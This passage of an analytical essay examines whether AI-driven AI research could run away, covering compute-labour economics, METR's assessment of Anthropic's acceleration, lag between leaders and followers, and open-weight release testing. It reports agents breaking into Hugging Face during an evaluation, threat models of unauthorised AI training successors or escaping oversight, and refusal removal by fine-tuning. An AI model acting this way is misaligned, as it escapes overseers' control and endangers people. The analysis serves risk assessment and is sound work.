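$r$ does not depend on the size of the owner's cluster, so in theory a small cluster could accelerate as a large one could, but from a much slower start. Suppose a large company needs a year for its first doubling and a smaller owner has a thousandth of its compute. If research output is proportional to the number of AI researchers, the smaller owner needs a thousand years. If parallel work overlaps so much that output grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, it needs about 32 years. Both figures unrealistically assume that the smaller owner learns nothing from anyone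 else, but they show that a process that could accelerate in theory may be too slow to be useful.

### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

The argument about returns treats research as thinking, and AI research also needs experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort $F$ with a formula that economists use for combining two inputs, called a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With $K$ for research compute and $L$ for labour, human or AI,

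$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

The share parameter $\gamma$ sets the weight on compute, and the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At $\sigma = 1$ the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

If a developer has a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more compute, the gain in research effort depends on how easily labour can substitute for compute. Assuming the two inputs have equal weight, research effort only about doubles with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it. With an elasticity of 1 it rises tenfold, and with an elasticity of 2 about thirtyfold.

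The elasticity also changes what an explosion requires. If it is above 1, labour can substitute for compute, and an explosion depends on whether the returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually caps research effort. Progress can then keep accelerating only if past discoveries make new ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, which seems right.

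Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers' labour from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies shift heavily towards the cheaper input, the two are probably good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58. But a research experiment may need to be nearly as large as a leading model to be informative, and leading models kept growing. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they found that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

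In the example with 100 times more labour, research effort would rise about 35-fold if the elasticity were 2.58 and not at all if it were zero.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from four companies, and they partly pieced together the wage data from job postings and salary websites. They also had no historical data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant. If it changed, the second estimate is affected most, because the assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. Wu's later work with Denain found that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to things other than final runs, which shows how little anyone knew about this split.

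The economics therefore depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in a large model. Whitfill and Wu represent this with a fixed multiplier. If a developer can learn from experiments a thousandth the size of its leading model, it can run a thousand times as many as it could at full size, but the bottleneck returns as the models grow. An AI that kept getting better at drawing conclusions from small runs might avoid this bottleneck.

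Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles to a runaway process, the cost of experiments and the months it takes to train a model from scratch. They find possible workarounds and conclude that the process could still happen. Reusing a base model, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.3, is an obvious way to save time, but it is unclear how many times in a row a developer could do this before needing a new base.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough today

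Models that treat research effort as a single quantity also have the odd implication that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the assumption were true, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Acceleration requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

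For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by that of research staff, about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale the ratio is

$$r_E = \frac{0.92}{0.86} = 1.07.$$

The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, the central estimate is 3.45, above the threshold of 1, but its interval of 0.60 to 8.22 also extends below that threshold.

The capability estimate is a bold extrapolation. There is no list of which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's 96 timed tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs a person. Tasks that METR can time and score may be easier to automate than the rest of research, in which case the estimate overstates how fast research will be automated.

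Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, and in another 37% only efficiency fell short. Tadepalli points out that the 49% depends on the ranges chosen, so it is not a probability of an intelligence explosion. The sampling is more useful for finding out what researchers need to measure. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of the draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth.

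This calculation counts only the chips that run AI researchers as compute. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so the result doesn't cover the constraints that matter most to someone with a small cluster.

To calculate the threshold, a 15% gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that the return to research is 1, because efficiency and research effort both triple every year, and that doubling a model's effective compute adds about 4.5 index points. They estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. That estimate comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from Claude, spread over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the speed-up.

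The 15% threshold is itself very sensitive to how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates of that range widely. Keeping their other assumptions and changing only this one gives:

| Growth in efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Required gain per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | pretraining, small scale | 42% |
| 2.5× | pretraining, frontier scale | 18% |
| 3× | pretraining | 15% |
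| 3.5× | all stages of development | 13% |
| 10× | all stages of development | 7% |

Today's industry would be past the threshold only on the highest estimate, and only if the generous 9% is right. The threshold may also be higher than the table suggests. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now more than tripling each year, a tripling of efficiency is a lower return on that effort.

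In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. That seems fair. The available data suggest that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, but they are too poor to show how close it is to becoming so.

An acceleration could also start and then stop. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half of the compute, then even reducing that process's compute to zero would only halve the compute needed for training, by the logic of Amdahl's law. Some processes also have natural limits. For example, a program that already runs at 50% of a chip's peak speed can at most double its performance. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, with AI helping most where checking whether a change worked takes few resources.

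### Cheaper methods

For someone with little compute, the most important trend is the falling cost of reaching a given level of ability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 on its basic prediction task by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. If the cost of the $20 million pretraining run fell threefold every year, it would be about $750,000 after three years. It would still be $6 million if it fell 1.5-fold a year, and $20,000 if it fell tenfold. But the run would only reach today's level of ability, and the best models will have improved by then.

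A small owner may not even get the average rate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency has improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, which is where the 2.5-fold and 1.5-fold estimates come from. Cunningham and colleagues show what an extreme version would mean. Let capability $C$ depend on algorithms $A$ and training compute $T$ as

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

If $T$ is fixed at 10, raising $A$ from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. After that, no algorithm can raise capability further until the owner gets more compute. Under this formula, an automated research group on a small cluster would make large gains at first and then stop improving.

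Perhaps training methods favour large runs because the people who developed them had ever larger clusters and looked for whatever worked there. Agents working for someone with 500 chips could look for methods that suit that scale. Finding them would help small owners but increase the risk to everyone else. Few well-funded researchers have had a reason to search for such methods, so nobody knows how many there are.

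### Rented chips and training over the internet

A developer can train a large model without owning a data centre. MiniMax rents all of its research compute from cloud providers, and Z.ai appears to rent most of its compute. Even leading companies such as Anthropic and Google rent some of SpaceX's capacity. At $2 per chip-hour, the illustrative pretraining run would occupy 10,000 rented chips for six weeks.

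Renting chips removes the need to buy hardware that will soon be out of date, but it does not make the work itself cheaper. It suits small experiments best, such as Athanor's campaign, which cost less in total than renting 560 chips for half a day. Renting chips for a pretraining run is harder because they have to exchange data constantly, so ten thousand chips scattered among many providers cannot replace ten thousand in one building.

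Training over the internet is an attempt to get around this. In ordinary training, the chips combine their gradients after every step. The gradients for 2.8 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, total 5.6 terabytes, which would take more than twelve hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets each site train by itself for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. Slow connections are much less of a handicap when the sites send data only once every 500 steps.

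However, the basic form of the method still requires each site to have a complete copy of the model and everything needed to train it. For Kimi K3, that means 560 chips at every site, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. The method could therefore link several modest data centres, but not thousands of home computers. It is far more practical for adapters or for models with a few billion parameters. The adapter in the earlier example would be about 72 gigabytes, which the same connection could send in ten minutes.

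Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. The machines that generate attempts don't need gradients, and they send back only text. A 30,000-token answer is roughly 120 kilobytes, so it arrives almost instantly. Each site still needs enough chips to run the model, about twenty for Kimi K3, and must receive updated weights from time to time.

Small experiments are the easiest to distribute because they need no connection to each other while they run. A thousand owners with eight chips each could test a thousand ideas on small models at once and share the results. Together they would have 8,000 chips, more than many companies have, but each experiment could use only eight. How much the group could discover would depend on how often ideas that work in small models also work in large ones.

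## Who could start a process, and whether a late start matters

Even a thousand cooperating owners would have a self-improvement process only if their discoveries produced a better model and that model did the next round of research. The leading closed developers are closest to this. Open-weight developers are perhaps a year behind in research ability. Whether that delay makes them harmless depends on the kind of danger.

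### What each actor has

Seven kinds of actor might try to start such a process:

| Actor | Model | Compute | Staff and data | Self-training | Agent-run post-training | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | their own unreleased models | billions of dollars a year | large research teams, records of past experiments | yes | yes | not yet |
| Open-weight developers | their own newest models | $141–216 million a year at MiniMax and Z.ai | full training teams, their own base models | yes | yes | no |
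| States | any open-weight model, perhaps a stolen closed one | national data centres, mostly of unknown size | whoever they can recruit | yes | yes | no |
| Well-funded start-ups | open-weight base models | rented clusters | small expert teams, sometimes data from users | yes | yes | no |
| University groups | open-weight models | small clusters | researchers and students, public data | yes | small models | no |
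| Individuals | open-weight models | a few rented chips | one person, public data | small models | small models | no |
| An AI system acting without authorisation | itself or a downloaded model | whatever it can take | no staff, any data it can reach | perhaps small models | perhaps small models | no |

The last column relies on public evidence, so it could be wrong about a secret project. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that today's AI can't build its successor without people but may soon be able to. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said his company was seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, which is probably true in the loose sense that AI is helping to build AI.

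Open-weight developers have the same kinds of resources as frontier companies, but in smaller amounts. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about a fourteenth as much on research compute as OpenAI. If one of them started a self-improvement process, it would have a strong reason to stop publishing its weights, because each release would give its rivals the same automated researchers. The first sign of its success might therefore be that it stops releasing open models.

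States are harder to assess. A government could combine the chips, staff and data of several companies, and most of the leading open-weight developers operate under China's government. But combining the resources of MiniMax and Z.ai would barely reduce OpenAI's advantage, so such a project would need to include the largest technology companies or obtain many new chips.

Start-ups can specialise, as Cursor did when it trained its coding models starting from a Kimi base model. University groups and some individuals can afford small experiments like Athanor's, and they could discover a method that somebody with more chips then uses.

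The most unusual entry in the table is an AI system acting without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and METR later found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. So agents can break rules together on a large scale. Training a capable successor unnoticed is much harder, because it takes hundreds of chips for days or weeks, and whoever pays for the chips usually monitors their use.

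Published assessments rate this risk as low for now. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's opinion, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

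The risk is probably greatest inside a developer, where AI agents already have chips, code and a legitimate reason to run training jobs. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company "may lose visibility" into some of its processes as Claude speeds them up. Anthropic plans to record all critical development work and to use AI to look for misconduct by insiders, including AI systems themselves.

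### How fast the leaders are moving

A follower's prospects depend on how fast the leaders are moving, and the best evidence on that comes from one company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic from the inside, using internal benchmark scores, data on compute and headcount, and about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to the passages quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

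The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave only 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

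The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz concedes that with only the public models, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in speed.

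METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration today, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR says it might be overestimating the acceleration because of non-AI causes, the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers, and unusually slow earlier progress at Anthropic. It might also be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates have recently risen further and the index has sometimes lagged behind real-world effects, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text.

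Outsiders can do little to check this, because Anthropic's redactions removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could become "a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a fair reason, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

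In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball mentions sceptics including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. They objected that the public evidence lacked rigour, or that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of the second objection, because it leaves out the chips that run research agents. If the speed-up came from using thousands of those chips, somebody with an equally good model but only a few hundred chips would get much less of it.

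#### What doubling implies about researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling a company's overall progress takes far more than doubling its researchers' speed. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, and AI researchers directly speed up only the methods. Let $g$ be the total growth rate and $m$ the part that comes from methods. To double $g$ without faster growth in compute, methods have to improve faster by a factor of

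$$\frac{m+g}{m} = 1 + \frac{g}{m}.$$

The factor is 3 if methods normally supply half of the growth, and 2.5 if they supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused.

Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't change, research output grows with the square root of labour, so raising output two- to threefold requires speeding up the researchers by a factor of between $2^2 = 4$ and $3^2 = 9$. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated their own speed-up at about 12.

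The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues thought Anthropic's engineers had overestimated even an earlier fourfold gain, and Cotra's calculation assumes that labour can replace experiments fairly easily. If labour and experiments had equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of only 0.5, extra labour alone could not have doubled Anthropic's overall progress. So either substitution is easier than that, or part of the acceleration came from something other than labour, such as cheaper experiments or more of them.

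Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, concludes from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful when a machine writes most of the code, and colleagues at METR disagree with him.

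#### Anthropic's threshold and its index

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company reaches it when it makes, or is expected to make, as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the baseline rate. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of how to read the company's statements about this. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research, but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. The evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In its August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*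 (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in its filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. It did not say when it expects further acceleration or how large that acceleration will be. This makes the decision hard to use as evidence of current speed, but developers behind the leader can still learn from it what the leader expects.

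Anthropic's other measure is an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and the index measures who leads the work, not how much the work improves the next model. Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead research there by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. That assumes the remaining tasks will be as easy to hand over as the early ones. METR's interviews suggest that AI still helps mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

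### The arithmetic of a head start

Suppose a month of ordinary progress is what a leading developer achieved in a month before the acceleration. A follower starts $L$ months behind, the leader moves at $a$ times the ordinary rate and the follower at $b$ times. After $t$ months the gap is

$$G(t) = L + (a-b)\,t.$$

With a lag of four months, a leader at twice the ordinary rate and a follower at the ordinary rate, the gap after a year is $4 + (2-1) \times 12 = 16$ months of ordinary progress. If the follower instead repeats the leader's whole path four months later, it speeds up too, and the gap settles at $2 \times 4 = 8$. METR's range for the leader's speed gives:

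| Leader's speed | Gap after a year, follower at the ordinary rate | Gap if the follower repeats the path four months later |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 28 | 12 |

The starting lag in research ability may be closer to ten months, in which case a leader progressing at twice the ordinary rate would end up 22 or 20 months ahead.

Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, illustrates how much progress such gaps can represent. In late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo. After two years of ordinary progress, Anthropic claimed that it could work on its own for more than 30 hours and build a messaging app. A gap of eight months is a third of that two-year period, and a gap of sixteen months is two-thirds.

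A follower's delay and its gap in ability can change at different rates. If it repeats the leader's path, it stays four months behind even while the gap in ability doubles. If it never speeds up, after a year it reaches the level the leader passed in the fourth month, so its delay has grown to eight months. The delay matters to someone planning defences, and the gap in ability matters to someone worried about one company overpowering everyone else.

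Followers will probably fall between the two cases. AI helps their researchers too, and a follower whose model is as good as the leader's was four months ago can get some of the help the leader got then. Published methods and distillation also keep them close. But the leader runs its agents on far more compute. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, guesses that it uses something like 10,000 times as much as outsiders do. If Anthropic's redactions hide what drives its speed-up, rivals will also find that speed-up harder to copy. A follower that managed 1.5 times the ordinary rate would be ten months behind after a year.

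The leading companies also have a financial advantage. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Companies can spend this revenue on more compute, which lets them do more research.

All of this assumes that the leader's speed is constant. Cotra warns in the title essay that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. At eight times the ordinary rate, a four-month delay would amount to 32 months of ordinary progress, more than the difference between the 2023 and 2025 versions of Claude. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during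 the study and it isn't confident in the result.

### If the leaders pause or lose their weights

If the leader stops completely, a follower closes the gap at its own speed. If the leader is eight months of ordinary progress ahead, a follower moving at the ordinary rate would catch up in eight months, and one moving twice as fast would catch up in four. After that, the follower would have to make the next discoveries itself.

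Anthropic has tried something much smaller, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. If progress were twice as fast as usual, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would lose three months of ordinary progress. Anthropic postponed only one training run, not all its research, so it lost less than that. Amodei still calls the delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

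Going by his numbers, a pause by one company would probably mainly help the next closed company. If Anthropic paused, an open-weight developer eight months behind it might still be six months behind the new leader. Open-weight developers would catch up only if all the leading companies paused for longer than the lag.

Outsiders also can't tell how much a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the new one, and that the company's commercial releases went ahead meanwhile. The article still accepts that Anthropic moved something, since a false claim in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also describes an earlier and larger sacrifice, when Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. Amodei thinks this probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

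The present delay is partly meant to protect the new model's weights from theft. A thief with a copy of the leader's best internal model would skip both the public lag and the extra months in which the company keeps the model to itself, so the lag estimates for open weights would not apply. The thief would still lack the company's chips, experimental records and next training run. If the thief couldn't improve the model and the leader continued to progress at twice the ordinary rate, the copy would be eight months of ordinary progress behind after four months.

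A state with large data centres would gain the most from a theft, because it has the compute that smaller actors lack. It might secretly use the model for research and narrow the gap further. If a thief published the weights, every actor in the table would have a frontier model on the same day, so a policy of keeping weights closed is only as effective as the developer's security.

### Whether danger depends on being behind

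Some people conclude that late starters are harmless because the leaders will have gone through the same stage first and will be able to deal with them. This argument assumes that the leaders will stay ahead, keep their own systems safe, and be able and willing to defend everyone else. It also assumes that how dangerous an AI system is depends only on how capable it is relative to the best systems of the day.

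That last assumption is right about some dangers. If the danger is that one actor overpowers other countries or companies, the leader is the main concern, because the actor would need to be stronger than they are. A follower that is eight or sixteen months behind is in a poor position to try, and its self-improvement process would also compete with a leader's process that had started earlier on more chips.

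Other dangers depend on absolute capability. Suppose an AI needs 20 months of ordinary progress beyond the leader's present level before it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. A leader progressing at twice the ordinary rate gets there after 10 months. A follower four months behind gets there after 14 months if it follows the same path, and after 24 if it stays at the ordinary rate. In the slower case, the leader is then 28 months of ordinary progress ahead, but that doesn't make the amateur's pathogen any less infectious. The head start gives people either 4 or 14 months to prepare, and how much that helps depends on how they use the time.

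A runaway process at a follower falls between these cases. Defenders with better AI might detect it, cut off its chips or stop it from spreading. But it might also do serious damage before they notice it, because a process can copy itself, steal money or attack a hospital without being the most advanced in the world. Its danger depends partly on how far behind it is and partly on what it can do to unprotected computers and people.

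It is also easy to overrate how much the leaders can help. A better model can find a flaw in a browser months before an open-weight model can attack it, but somebody still has to repair the browser and every user has to install the repair. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks in the interval between discovery and installation. Vaccines and stronger water systems take far longer than software repairs. A four-month lead could be enough for software that updates itself but almost useless for a factory that replaces its controls every twenty years. A leader that could shut down a dangerous follower in another country may also hesitate to do it.

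The assumption that leaders stay safe could be wrong. If the first self-improvement process goes out of control at a frontier company, late starters would not be the main problem, but nobody would be safer. Even Ball, who thinks fears of a runaway are exaggerated, says it would be a bad idea to let AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight.

Followers can make that outcome more likely without catching up. A company two years ahead can spend six months checking a new model before using it for research, but a company with a four-month lead would lose it by doing so. Open-weight developers add to the pressure to shorten such checks when they are close behind, but rival closed companies probably add more because they are closer.

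## What release decisions and rules can change

A company that runs its model as a service can watch how people use it, limit what they do and switch it off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide, as Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

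No government order could withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading over three million times a month. An open-weight developer therefore has to find the dangers before publishing, including those that other people could add later.

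### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it lets OpenAI make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, which is harder when it can't monitor the users.

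Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who had expert staff, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train one version of the model for biology and another for hacking, and kept both private.

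Extra training easily removed almost all of the model's refusals of unsafe requests and left it about as capable as before. In biology, the altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below High, by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1. Training for hacking achieved little. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

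OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, and found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests.

Developers can reasonably ask how much risk a model adds to what is already available, but that can't be their only question. Suppose every developer may publish a model up to three points more dangerous than the best one already available. After ten releases, open-weight models could be thirty points more dangerous, even though every developer followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues also warn about this and say that developers should consider the absolute level of risk as well.

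### The missing test for AI research

Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because they judged that gpt-oss was far from the High threshold and thought that a little more training was unlikely to improve the necessary skills much. The first reason was probably right in 2025. The second looks weaker since Gao and colleagues used fine-tuning to make a fairly small open-weight model much better at training other models, although they tested only that one kind of research task.

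OpenAI's thresholds would also be hard for an open-weight developer to use, because they depend on how much a model speeds up OpenAI's staff using OpenAI's chips. The same model might speed up a poorer company much less. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* also criticizes OpenAI for judging its own results. GPT-5.5's system card names outside testers for biology, hacking and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement. The essay tentatively suggests a more concrete line based on producing a paper good enough for the NeurIPS conference, which it says takes a good researcher about two months. That would be easier to check, but a model could write an acceptable paper without being able to build a better model.

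In a closer equivalent to the gpt-oss study, the developer would fine-tune the model for AI research, give it the best available harness and have it post-train a copy of itself. The developer would then use secret tasks to test whether the copy was a better trainer than the original. It could also give the same job to the best open-weight model already available, to see how much the release would add. For a model the size of Kimi K3, renting the chips for a ten-day trial would cost roughly $270,000, and Z.ai and MiniMax could easily afford several trials. But the trial would itself be one cycle of a closed loop, and after the attack on Hugging Face it isn't safe to assume that an evaluation will stay inside its own computers.

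Even a good test goes out of date. A better harness made GLM-5.2 a better trainer without any change to its weights. GLM-5.3 is a more serious warning. By Z.ai's own figures, about two months of further post-training more than doubled the ExploitBench score. Wallace and colleagues had trained gpt-oss on only 264 hacking puzzles, which they listed as a weakness of their study, while Z.ai used far more varied practice tasks. A "worst case" is only the worst one team could manage with the data and methods it had at the time, so a prudent developer would leave a large margin below any threshold. Governments could also retest popular open-weight models every few months. They couldn't recall a model that had become dangerous, but they could warn the people who need to prepare.

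Other developers' frameworks don't fill the gap. Meta's February 2025 framework covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons, but not self-improvement. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, promised at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 to set risk thresholds and publish a framework, but METR's 2025 collection of twelve company frameworks contained none from China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with "red lines" and "yellow lines" that serve as earlier warnings, and their accompanying tests included autonomous AI research. Their framework does not bind the companies that release the leading models.

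### GLM-5.3 and staged release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners controlled access. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Axios reported that the company admitted it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

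Z.ai put the GLM-5.3 weights online on 28 August under a stricter licence than the very permissive MIT licence it used for GLM-5.2. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* explains that companies which host the model for customers and earn above a certain amount must first pass a security review by Z.ai. This requirement can constrain large cloud companies, which have contracts and reputations to lose, but not a criminal with a private server. Before releasing these weights, Z.ai had released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence.

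If defenders already had three to seven months' warning from closed models, the two-week delay lengthened it by only 7% to 15%. In October, Epoch AI still found that GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox users who were waiting for fixes. A longer delay would help more, but only until another open-weight developer released an equally capable model. Kimi K3 matched GLM-5.3 on a general index, so Z.ai alone could not have given defenders an extra six months.

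Delays also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because the leading American models had refused to help. A staged release gives new abilities to large, well-connected organisations first, while small hospitals and volunteer programmers wait.

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, wants closed developers to make staged releases as well. Its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting American companies cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they publish capable open-weight models on a schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The effect on the lag would depend on the schedule. If the lag were six months, releasing year-old models would add little to what people can already download, while releasing three-month-old models would halve the lag.

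### Safeguards inside the weights

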